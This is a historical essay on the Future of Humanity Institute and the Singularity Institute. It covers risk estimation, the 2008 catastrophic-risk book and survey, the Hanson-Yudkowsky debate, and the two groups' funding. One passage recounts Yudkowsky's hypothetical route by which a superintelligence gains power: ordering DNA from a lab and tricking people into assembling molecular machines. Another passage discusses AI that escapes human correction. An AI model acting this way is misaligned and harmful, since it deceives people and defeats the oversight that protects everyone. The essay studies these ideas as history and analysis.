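The risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument, so having a second team check the argument would be more useful than having the first team calculate another decimal place.

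Experts may go wrong more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cited research on medical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" covers mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete. He estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his time did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

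The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was a good test case. An influential analysis put the risk of producing a dangerous strangelet there below two in a billion per year, but that figure depended on about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

Physicists gave even smaller figures for the Large Hadron Collider, the European machine that started work in 2009. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)*, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability that a black hole would destroy the Earth below 10⁻⁴⁰ at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the physics was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but 10²²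 times Mangano's figure.

Ord and colleagues praised Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings for using several arguments, so that a mistake in one would not invalidate the others. Several theories imply that small black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already be evident from those produced by natural collisions. If that is also wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

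Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis before the machine started. With 6.5 billion people alive, an accepted limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be at most 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had shown it was that low.

The weakest part of the method is estimating the danger if an argument fails, which nobody knows how to do. People often reach true conclusions by bad arguments, and an error in the calculations for a bridge doesn't mean that the bridge will fall. The equation gives a good reason to distrust an extremely small estimate of risk, but it often can't provide a better estimate.

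Another worry is that the method would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also applied the equation to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's one-in-a-billion figure is right, the remaining 10% chance of a one-in-a-million risk raises the overall figure to about one in 10 million.

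Their main example of a mistake may be wrong. They said that the accelerator's safety case had ignored selection effects, and that the machine had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed. If Thomas is right, the safety case needed little correction. That would weaken the example but support their general warning, because experts at FHI would have made the mistake.

### From natural risks to human-made ones

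FHI's work on natural risks later led to a limit on the chance of human extinction from all natural causes, including ones nobody has thought of. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant chance of about 1 in 14,000 of ending the species each year, its chance of surviving this long would have been about one in a million. They therefore concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000.

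Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether selection effects could bias the result. If only a species with a long history can develop science, every scientist will find a long history. In their main model, this changed the limits by less than a factor of two. It mattered much more only if they assumed science could hardly ever develop early, which they found implausible. Thomas thinks no correction is needed, so the limit holds on either view.

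Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, natural causes would take about 4,000 years to reach a 25% chance of human extinction. In 2002, Bostrom had considered 25% the lowest reasonable estimate of the overall risk of existential disaster. Anyone who expects a risk that large within the next few centuries must therefore think that nearly all of it comes from human activity.

A human-made danger such as nuclear war could easily exceed the natural limit. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed. Both inputs are guesses, but the risk would still exceed the natural limit if one of them were four times too high.

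Bostrom had already put asteroids and natural diseases near the bottom of his list of sudden disasters, so the statistics supported a judgement he had made without them. They did not help him rank the human-made dangers at the top. Two hundred thousand years without advanced AI provide almost no evidence about what such an AI would do. Ćirković and colleagues counted AI among the human-made risks and wrote that deep history generally provides little information about them. When FHI asked experts about such risks in 2008, it could only collect their opinions.

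The equation in *Probing the Improbable* doesn't supply the missing figure either. It matters most when someone claims that a risk is almost zero. By contrast, *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny" and argues that people have to rely on rough expert judgement. If an expert puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes that estimate.

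The equation can also lower a very high estimate. Suppose someone argues that a superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone. If the argument has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the danger would then be 5%, the overall risk is

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68, or 68%.

But the 95%, the 30% and the 5% all have to come from somewhere else, and for AI they mostly come from arguments about how a particular kind of machine would behave. Bostrom's example of the superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator is one such argument. Judging it requires asking whether engineers would give a machine that goal, whether the machine would keep the goal once it understood what they had meant, and whether it could gain enough power to ignore them.

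Tegmark and Bostrom could put an upper bound on the rate of vacuum decay without knowing what triggers it, and a physicist could check their work without having an opinion about superintelligence. Yudkowsky had concentrated since 2001 on what a self-improving AI would want and do. His conclusions were much harder to test, but they addressed the danger that FHI's statistics could not measure.

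## 2008: AI as one chapter among many, and the argument that it decides the rest

In July 2008 Yudkowsky published his main argument for putting AI first, in a book that Bostrom co-edited about every kind of worldwide disaster. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) gave AI one of its 22 chapters. In that chapter, Yudkowsky argued that success with AI would help with nearly every other danger, and that failure would make the others irrelevant.

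The editors conceived the book in 2004, before FHI existed, while Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade, was visiting Oxford. So they already wanted to cover many dangers at once before Martin's gift or any grant gave them a reason to.

### Thirteen dangers in one book

The book has an introduction, eight background chapters and 13 chapters on particular dangers.

| Part | Subjects of the chapters |
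|---|---|
| Background | The distant future of the universe; evolution; beliefs about the end of the world; biases in judgement; selection effects; systems analysis; insurance; public policy |
| Risks from nature | Supervolcanoes; comets and asteroids; exploding stars and other radiation from space |
| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change; pandemics; AI; physics experiments; social collapse |
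| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) sets a fairly low bar for inclusion. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion counts as a global catastrophe, one that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion does not, and the editors left the cases in between vague. The Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book recommended the 576-page volume to students, academics, policymakers and anyone else interested in "the big issues of our time".

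Bostrom and Ćirković gave several reasons for studying such different dangers together. Some of the dangers have similar effects. Large asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war would all put soot and dust into the atmosphere and cool the climate, so a grain reserve larger than the world's two-month supply would help after any of them. Some of the dangers also raise the same problems of method, such as selection effects. The editors also worried that people who consider one risk at a time may become "unduly fixated on the one or two dangers" that have caught the public's or the experts' imagination, or may reduce one risk in a way that increases another. A critic could have made the same complaint about the Singularity Institute, though the editors did not mention it.

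Yet their own view of AI was close to Yudkowsky's. They described machines with more general intelligence than people as one of the main challenges to humanity's future, "arguably, even as *the* main challenge", and wrote that a friendly superintelligence could remove many of the other risks. They also called AI more controversial than pandemics, and not imminent. Their conclusion listed nuclear war, biotechnology and social collapse among the dangers that were already substantial or would be within about ten years. They placed AI, nanotechnology and totalitarianism later, but said all three might be existential.

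Their rule of thumb was to give most attention to the largest or most urgent risks, since nobody should install a burglar alarm while the house is on fire. The rule does not settle what to do about a risk that is very large but distant. Yudkowsky answered that safeguards against AI would take many years to design and that nobody would know when the danger was coming.

Among the book's subjects, AI had most in common with nanotechnology. Nobody had built a superintelligence or a molecular factory, whereas historians could count the victims of past plagues and the world had about 26,000 nuclear weapons in 2007. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism was partly speculative too. He argued that tyrannies have tended to fail when a leader dies or when people can see that life is better abroad. Life-extending drugs and a single world government could remove both weaknesses. The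 editors defended such chapters by arguing that a book limited to risks with good statistics would leave out many of the biggest risks.

They warned readers not to treat a chapter's length as a measure of how seriously they took its subject. The AI chapter is 38 pages long, against 21 for nuclear war. Of the 13, only the chapter on nuclear terrorism is longer. Yudkowsky was the only contributor besides Ćirković to write or co-write two chapters.

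His other chapter described ten common errors of judgement that could affect anyone's view of any of these risks. For example, people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall a case of it, so a disaster that has never happened seems less likely than it is. Their concern also barely grows with the number of possible victims. Yudkowsky thought that contemplating extinction could put people into a different way of thinking, in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive.

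This chapter would have been just as useful to someone who worked on asteroids, and it fitted FHI's programme on methodology well. It also gave readers a reason to be careful with Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. One of the errors it describes, the conjunction fallacy, is to judge a story more probable when it has more detail, although each added detail could turn out to be false.

### The Oxford conference and its survey

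FHI held a conference on the same subject in Oxford from 17 to 20 July. The Oxford Martin School's *Book launch for "Global Catastrophic Risks"* (2008) dates the book's launch to the first day. Sandberg considers the conference an important milestone in creating an academic community around these risks.

The programme was as broad as the book. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) cover 21 talks, one mainly about AI and two about comets and asteroids. Yudkowsky gave the AI talk and called AI "the wild card" because intelligence is hard to analyse and people therefore tend to overlook it. In another talk, on how to think rationally about the end of the world, he compared the problem to landing on the Moon, which engineers could not do until people began treating the Moon as a destination instead of a subject for stories.

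In an informal survey, the participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100 (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The table shows the median answers.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
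| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

AI ranks seventh out of eight as a cause of a million deaths but joint first as a cause of extinction. The respondents apparently expected most disasters to leave survivors. Their median probability of extinction from nuclear war is a tenth of their median probability of a billion deaths from it, and for engineered pandemics it is a fifth. For AI the two medians are the same, which suggests that many respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

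These respondents did not think that AI outweighed everything else. They rated extinction from nanotechnology weapons as likely as extinction from AI, and extinction from war as slightly less likely. Their 5% estimate for AI was only about a quarter of the 19% they gave for extinction from any cause. Someone following maxipok could not decide which risk to work on from the medians alone.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected biases of the kind Yudkowsky had described to affect the guesses. They did not give the number of respondents. People who go to a four-day conference on catastrophe are also likely to be more worried than other experts. The questions differ slightly, with some covering deaths from all events of a certain kind and others only deaths from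 the biggest event. The survey is useful evidence of what this group believed in 2008 but very weak evidence about the dangers themselves.

The participants also gave advice to policymakers. Several wanted fewer nuclear weapons, and the group showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement. Some advised against funding these technologies, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop them first, which was roughly the Singularity Institute's original plan.

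### The case for one decisive problem

Yudkowsky's case starts from what intelligence has done so far. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, and that difference was enough to take people from caves to skyscrapers. Every other danger people have created, from hydrogen bombs to engineered viruses, is a product of the same intelligence. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine with much more intelligence would be fundamentally different from a new weapon, because it could invent weapons, defences and technologies that nobody had thought of.

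He then argued that such a machine might arrive suddenly, through an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI compares this process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. The physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and as long as *k* was below 1, any reaction died out. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, they slowly withdrew the last control rod. At *k* = 1.0006 the reaction kept itself going and doubled every two minutes, because the neutrons went through about 1,200 generations in that time and

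1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.

Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to another 0.9994 improvements on average. A single improvement then leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,700

before the process stops. If the figure is 1.0006 instead, the process has no natural end. A tiny difference in the AI could therefore make an enormous difference to the result, and programmers who had made slow and steady progress for decades might suddenly find that their program no longer needed them. Yudkowsky drew the lesson that the speed of AI research is no guide to the speed of an AI, just as the years it took to build the reactor were no guide to how fast its neutrons moved.

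In Fermi's reactor, each neutron was about as likely to split an atom as the one before it. The comparison leaves out the possibility that an AI's improvements get harder to find, as Hanson had suggested in 1998. In that case, *k* would fall as the AI gets better and might drop below 1 long before the AI is superintelligent.

Yudkowsky also expected a fast AI to gain physical power quickly. He calculated that the laws of physics allow a brain to work a million times as fast as a human one, doing a year's thinking every 31 seconds. He imagined such an AI working out how proteins fold, emailing a DNA design to a laboratory that makes DNA to order, and getting someone to mix the resulting proteins through payment or trickery. The proteins would form a crude molecular machine, which would build better ones. He thought this could take about a week.

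Because that story has many steps, a reader who remembers the conjunction fallacy should doubt that events would follow it exactly. Yudkowsky offered it only as one route he could think of, and argued that a better mind would find another if this one was blocked. His argument requires only that some fast route exists, which is a weaker claim but much harder to check.

If the AI gets that far, its goals determine what happens next. Yudkowsky saw no reason for them to include human welfare unless its makers had put it there correctly. The AI could harm people without hating them, since "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He distinguished between choosing a bad goal and failing to give the AI the intended goal. He also rejected the hope that a clever AI would notice a mistake in its program and do what the programmers meant. The program is the AI, so it will care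 about what they meant only if they have written it to care. If they tried to do this by telling a superintelligence to make them as satisfied as possible with its behaviour, it might rewrite their brains.

A Friendly AI could deal with most other dangers. Yudkowsky repeated the ordering argument about nanotechnology and extended it to any technology that carries a catastrophic risk without making AI easier or harder.

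He also doubted that humanity could survive for long by managing its dangers one at a time. A species that faces a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction every year has a 90% chance of surviving a century but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 years. To last a million years, it has to reduce the yearly risk almost to zero. He did not believe that human institutions could ever be that reliable, given how close the United States and the Soviet Union had come to nuclear war in 1962. Minds better than ours might be, so he saw safe superintelligence as the solution and ordinary precautions as a way to gain time.

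Finally, hardly anyone was working on the problem. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", listed creativity and self-improvement among its topics but did not mention safety. Yudkowsky wrote that more than fifty years later AI researchers still did not see Friendly AI as part of their job. He knew of a few exceptions, including a section in the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. He feared that the field was perfecting techniques that would be no use for building a Friendly AI. One example he gave was neural networks, now the basis of the leading AI systems, because their users can't see how they reach decisions.

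The institute based its public case on the same reasoning. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by an intelligence explosion.

### What exclusive focus requires

Someone who accepts only part of this argument can conclude that AI is a serious danger without concluding that it should come first. The table lists the premises each conclusion needs.

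| Premise | Needed for | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can become far more intelligent than people | Both conclusions | AI may still do harm, but people remain able to control it |
| Good values do not arise by default | Both conclusions | Most superintelligences are safe without special work |
| Self-improvement is fast | AI before everything else | People can watch AI develop and correct some of their mistakes |
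| One project can gain a decisive lead | AI before everything else | Laws and agreements among many developers may matter more than one good design |
| A Friendly AI can control the other dangers | AI before everything else | The other dangers remain and need their own researchers |
| Superintelligence arrives before some other disaster | AI before everything else | Humanity may not survive to benefit from it |
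| Few people work on the problem | AI before everything else | An extra researcher may do more good in another field |

A slow transition shared among many companies could still go badly, for instance if they all built machines with the same mistaken goals. There is therefore reason to worry about AI either way, but the speed of the transition and whether it has a single winner affect what to do about it.

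Yudkowsky compared plans that need everybody to cooperate, plans that need a majority (such as passing a law), and plans that a small group can carry out alone. He dismissed the first kind. He argued that a majority is enough if the first powerful AI can't do catastrophic damage, because most researchers will want to build safe machines and can learn from one another's successes. But if the first powerful AI can seize control of the world, one team has to succeed on its first attempt before anyone careless builds one. Yudkowsky thought the second case more likely. He also thought it far easier to raise $100 million for such a team than to change global politics.

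He recommended preparing for the fast case even if it was uncertain, since a bridge that can carry trucks can also carry cars. That is sensible if the same safety methods work in both cases. But, as in 2001, he refused to rely on any method in which programmers monitor an AI and correct it against its will. These may be among the most useful methods if AI develops slowly, so an institute that neglects them could be poorly prepared for that case.

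A hypothetical example shows how much the date of superintelligence matters. Suppose the other dangers together carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence arrives in 20 years with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving both is about 49%. Halving the other risks would raise this by half a percentage point, while cutting the AI risk by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, would raise it by almost five points.

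The result is different if superintelligence is 100 years away and has only a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of survival is then about 81%. Halving the other risks would raise it by more than four percentage points, while cutting the AI risk by a tenth would raise it by less than one. The case for AI first depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives and how dangerous it is. Yudkowsky gave neither a date nor a figure for the overall risk in his chapter.

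The Singularity Institute could justify its own focus on AI with weaker premises than these. In 2008 thousands of people worked on infectious diseases and nuclear weapons, and only a handful worked on Friendly AI. Even if AI was not the greatest danger, specialising in it was reasonable if the institute's few researchers were likely to do more good there than in the larger fields. The institute needed the stronger premises only when it argued that other people should also put their money and effort into AI first.

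### Hanson's doubts about a single winner

The best-known opposition to the premise about one decisive project came from Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an FHI research associate. He debated Yudkowsky in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI had started two years earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability.

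Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders have a set of tools useful for improving one another. They plan to keep the improvements secret and repeat the process until their costs are so low that they can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. At most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

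Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who came close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the computer mouse, video conferencing, linked documents and email, years before most people had heard of any of them. Hanson argued that if a small group with the right idea and a long lead could take over the world, this one should have had a chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

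Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial insight, and doubted that much would have changed if Engelbart had traveled through time to see modern software. Useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools. He expected the same of AI, and so thought a project working alone would fall behind the rest of the economy.

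He also listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead. A big lead is more likely when a few design choices are crucial, or when an early success helps to win the next round. It is less likely if competitors can copy one another, share standards, buy parts from one another or own shares in one another. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier changes, such as the rise of the first form of life, mainly because information had become much easier to copy. This made him optimistic about the next big change.

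### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky first objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly" for an innovation that let one competitor dominate the rest. He thought a mind more powerful than all others could be perfectly Friendly if it did not kill people or order them around. Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then agreed with every condition on the list. He added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve further, and whether one AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and keep the others out.

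They therefore agreed about much of the theory but disagreed about how it applied to AI. Yudkowsky thought an AI's improvements would build on one another far more strongly than Engelbart's could. A better text editor might help an engineer write faster but left the engineer's brain unchanged, whereas an AI would be improving the thing that did the thinking. Engelbart's team also depended on other companies for its computer chips and on a power station for its electricity, and could not improve either. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would gain more from their past successes than human teams with good tools would.

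Yudkowsky thought the development of AI was best compared to the evolution of the human brain. Human beings overtook chimpanzees completely, and chimpanzees could not copy the improvement in the way a farmer could copy a neighbour's seeds or a factory owner a rival's machines. He expected AI projects to resemble separate species, with designs too different for one to easily use another's improvements. He also thought that success might depend on a few large insights, and that computers might already be powerful enough for a program to improve enormously as soon as someone found them.

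He added that a balance among many AIs would not necessarily protect people. The AIs might trade improvements while human brains stayed the same, and then agree on a future that had no place for humanity. This would make AI dangerous even if Hanson was right about the economy, though one careful team finishing first would no longer be enough to keep people safe.

Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008) predicts that an AI will at some point become able to improve itself, and that a rapid series of improvements will then take it close to the limits of its hardware. One reader objected that being able to improve itself does not necessarily start such a series, which is the same doubt about the value of *k*. Hanson also had doubts about secrecy, and was told that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

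Hanson argued from only a handful of great changes in the economy and Yudkowsky from only one species, and no one had seen an AI that could redesign itself. Hanson's explanation for why farming and industry spread is plausible, and a computer program is even easier to copy than a plough once somebody publishes or steals it. But a company can keep a program on its own machines and sell only the results, which nobody can do with a plough. Hanson and Yudkowsky did not reach agreement, and they debated the same question again in person in 2011.

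Hanson's view of the future also affected what he thought worth doing. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* is about disasters that begin small and grow as trust and trade break down. He proposed a permanently inhabited refuge, perhaps in a deep mine, from which a few survivors could rebuild society. Bostrom and Ćirković thought the idea worth exploring but noted that his concern about social collapse did not apply to superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagined it, because in that scenario people would be either completely safe or completely doomed.

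## 2006 to 2012: readers, audiences and donors

The people an organisation has to persuade depend on the danger it wants to reduce. Governments control nuclear weapons and vaccine programmes, and insurers already pay for floods and earthquakes, so researchers who study every kind of catastrophe have many people to advise. Yudkowsky thought that human survival might depend on one careful team building the first superintelligence. To form that team, the Singularity Institute needed a few exceptional mathematicians and programmers, and donors to pay them.

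Between 2006 and 2012, the two institutes largely attracted the audiences one would expect from their priorities. They also shared a blog and some of its readers, who by 2011 were openly debating which institute should get their next donation.

### Governments, insurers and the press

FHI published mostly in journals and with university presses, and its members then took their ideas to people with practical responsibilities. On 21 July 2008, the day after its conference on global catastrophic risks ended, FHI and another Oxford group, the Policy Foresight Programme, held a workshop for academics and policymakers. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Record of the workshop on policy foresight and global catastrophic risks* (2008), they met to discuss what governments, especially Britain's, could do immediately to help society withstand a catastrophe. This question suits people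 who study many dangers at once, but it has little bearing on the superintelligence Yudkowsky feared.

Insurers were another audience. Sandberg recounts that Peter Taylor, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, started the Lighthill Risk Network to give insurers and financial firms access to scientists who study risk. Taylor wrote in the abstract of a talk for the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* that computer models had let insurers estimate many extreme risks they once could not, but would probably fall short with new threats such as biotechnology. Modellers can simulate thousands of hurricane seasons from records of past storms, but they have no such records for engineered pandemics.

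In 2010 Bostrom advised the insurer Amlin, which then contributed £900,000 to joint research with FHI on systemic risk. This was about 70% of what the Oxford Martin School gave FHI between 2006 and 2012. Systemic risk can arise, for example, when many insurers rely on the same model and so all make the same mistake. The money funded work on how models fail, which interested both Amlin and FHI. An insurer has less reason to fund research on extinction, because it would have no claims to pay afterwards.

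Amlin's contribution is one of many items in *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a statement the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's national assessment of research. The statement also lists advice from Bostrom to the US State Department's Global Futures Forum, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the consulting firm Booz Allen, and a year on a World Economic Forum council on catastrophic risks.

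Oxford had an incentive to present this influence favorably, because the assessment affects a university's public funding. The list shows that officials and companies wanted to hear from Bostrom, but it contains little evidence that they changed a decision because of him. In one example, the Royal Society published a report from a meeting Bostrom had advised on, and the report then reached the American president's bioethics commission. As evidence of the report's effect there, the university cited a closing summary that described the commission's day as "rich in input".

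The university's statement mentions AI once, in a list of the subjects covered by *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It notes that Bostrom sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, but describes the institute as bringing rational analysis and strategy to the challenges facing humanity, and leaves out AI. The writer presumably thought that assessors in philosophy would accept the general description more readily.

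Journalists also preferred the broad subject. In an article in *The Observer* about designer viruses, new weapons and asteroids, Bostrom discussed how to prepare for the worst (Oxford Martin School newsletter, 2010). A 2012 interview with him in *The Atlantic* ran to more than 5,000 words and, by the university's count, was read over half a million times. Sandberg recalls that FHI never had trouble getting attention and often worried about having too much, since interviews took time and newspapers sometimes garbled the research.

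### Investors, programmers and readers of fan fiction

The Singularity Institute met many of its supporters at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference it started in 2006 with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular writer on the Singularity. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong contributor's review of the institute's tax filings, reports that admission was free until 2008 and that the Summit made a surplus in 2010. Recordings of the talks reached hundreds of thousands of people online.

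Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, thought the audience mattered more than press coverage. He wrote that the 2009 Summit in New York drew nearly a thousand people, including many venture capitalists, scientists, entrepreneurs and talented students. Another LessWrong user pointed out that reporters often wrote about Kurzweil's version of the Singularity. This was a drawback because Kurzweil was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and someone could attend a whole Summit and leave thinking the Singularity was simply good news.

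Yudkowsky reached a different public through his writing. From late 2006 he posted on FHI's blog Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 he used those posts to launch LessWrong. They included the "Sequences", about a million words, mostly on how to think clearly. A year later he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. It had nearly 15,000 reader reviews by September 2011.

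This was an unusual way to promote AI research, but it attracted some of the people the institute needed. Timelines records that several of the institute's larger donors first discovered it through the Harry Potter story. Many participants in its Visiting Fellows programme, which brought students and graduates to work with the staff for a few months, had found the institute through LessWrong.

Both institutes claimed some credit for LessWrong. Shulman described FHI's part as mainly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing for Overcoming Bias. Even so, the institutes shared the site's readers, who could follow FHI's work on selection effects in one post and Yudkowsky's views on superintelligence in the next. Bostrom and Shulman both answered questions on the site.

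Most of the Singularity Institute's money came from a few rich people. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. *SIAI—An Examination* expresses surprise that the institute depended on so few people rather than on many small donors. If these donors had stopped giving, the institute's reserves would not have lasted a year.

These gifts don't prove that the donors put AI first. Thiel, for example, seemed to favour faster innovation in general, which fits poorly with the belief that AI will be catastrophic unless someone first solves a difficult problem. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a clearer case. According to the institute's staff, Tallinn spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. In the winter of 2010–11 he and Edwin Evans matched other people's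 gifts up to $125,000.

### Counting what each institute produced

In September 2011 Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor who was deciding where to give money, tried to compare the two institutes' achievements. In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Sotala (2011) took FHI's figures from its own achievement report. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so Sotala compiled its record from its blog and list of publications.

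| 2008 to 2010 | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15, including talks and working papers |
| Citations | 59 to the journal articles; 15 to the brain emulation roadmap; 22 to the book *Human Enhancement* | 1 |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 from January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |
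| Policy advice | 23 groups or events | None listed |
| Events | 3 | A Singularity Summit every year, and several others |
| Online readers | Shared some credit for LessWrong | Over 1 million unique visitors to LessWrong by the end of 2010 |
| Income | About $711,000 from October 2008 to September 2009 | $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 |

Sotala found FHI's record much more impressive overall but noted that it was less tightly focused on AI.

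The citation counts are less decisive than they look, because a single paper on the ethics of cognitive enhancement drew 39 of the 59 citations to FHI's articles. FHI listed it as a 2009 paper, but Bostrom had posted a draft in 2006, so people had more time to cite it. The other 21 articles had 20 citations in total. *Probing the Improbable*, the paper on flawed safety arguments, came second with five.

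Including the book and the roadmap, at least 61 of FHI's 96 citations were to work on enhancement. Academic readers were therefore mostly using research from the programme least related to extinction. David Althaus, another LessWrong user, raised the related problem that several of FHI's researchers did not seem to work on existential risk, so the totals could mislead a donor who cared only about that.

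Althaus also estimated FHI's income. According to FHI's annual report, it received about £231,000 in donations for the year, and roughly half of its budget came from the Oxford Martin School. Doubling the donations gives £462,000, or about $711,000. The estimate fits the school's average of roughly £200,000 a year. If the Singularity Institute's income was spread evenly through 2008 and 2009, it received about $578,000 over the same twelve months. FHI would then have had about a quarter more money, which can't explain a difference of 59 citations to one.

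But income is a poor measure of what either institute could spend on research. Oxford took a share of FHI's money for offices and services, and two former workers stole $118,803 from the Singularity Institute in 2009. FHI was also short of people. Bostrom and Sandberg were its only research staff for half of the two years covered by its report. The Singularity Institute paid salaries to three people in 2008 and 2009.

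The LessWrong figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts someone who left after ten seconds the same as someone who read the Sequences and changed careers. Sotala thought the Sequences might have more influence than all of both institutes' papers combined, but admitted that this was very hard to quantify. The comparison shows that each institute was far ahead with the audience it was trying to reach, but not which audience would do more to reduce the risk from AI.

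### Was the Singularity Institute's focus exclusive?

By 2011 much of the Singularity Institute's work was not AI research. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the American charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff that February. Karnofsky's notes (2011) describe in unusual detail how they spent their time.

Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. Anna Salamon and Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic journals. Jasen Murray ran the fellows programme, which a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" was about to replace. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of confusing research on popular subjects such as diet and nutrition. Two others were preparing work for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad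 as a person's.

The mission on the institute's tax filings had also widened. The 2007 wording, about "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and a research community around it, was still entirely about AI. It fitted the work of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined that year, became director of research and led the institute's work on OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI.

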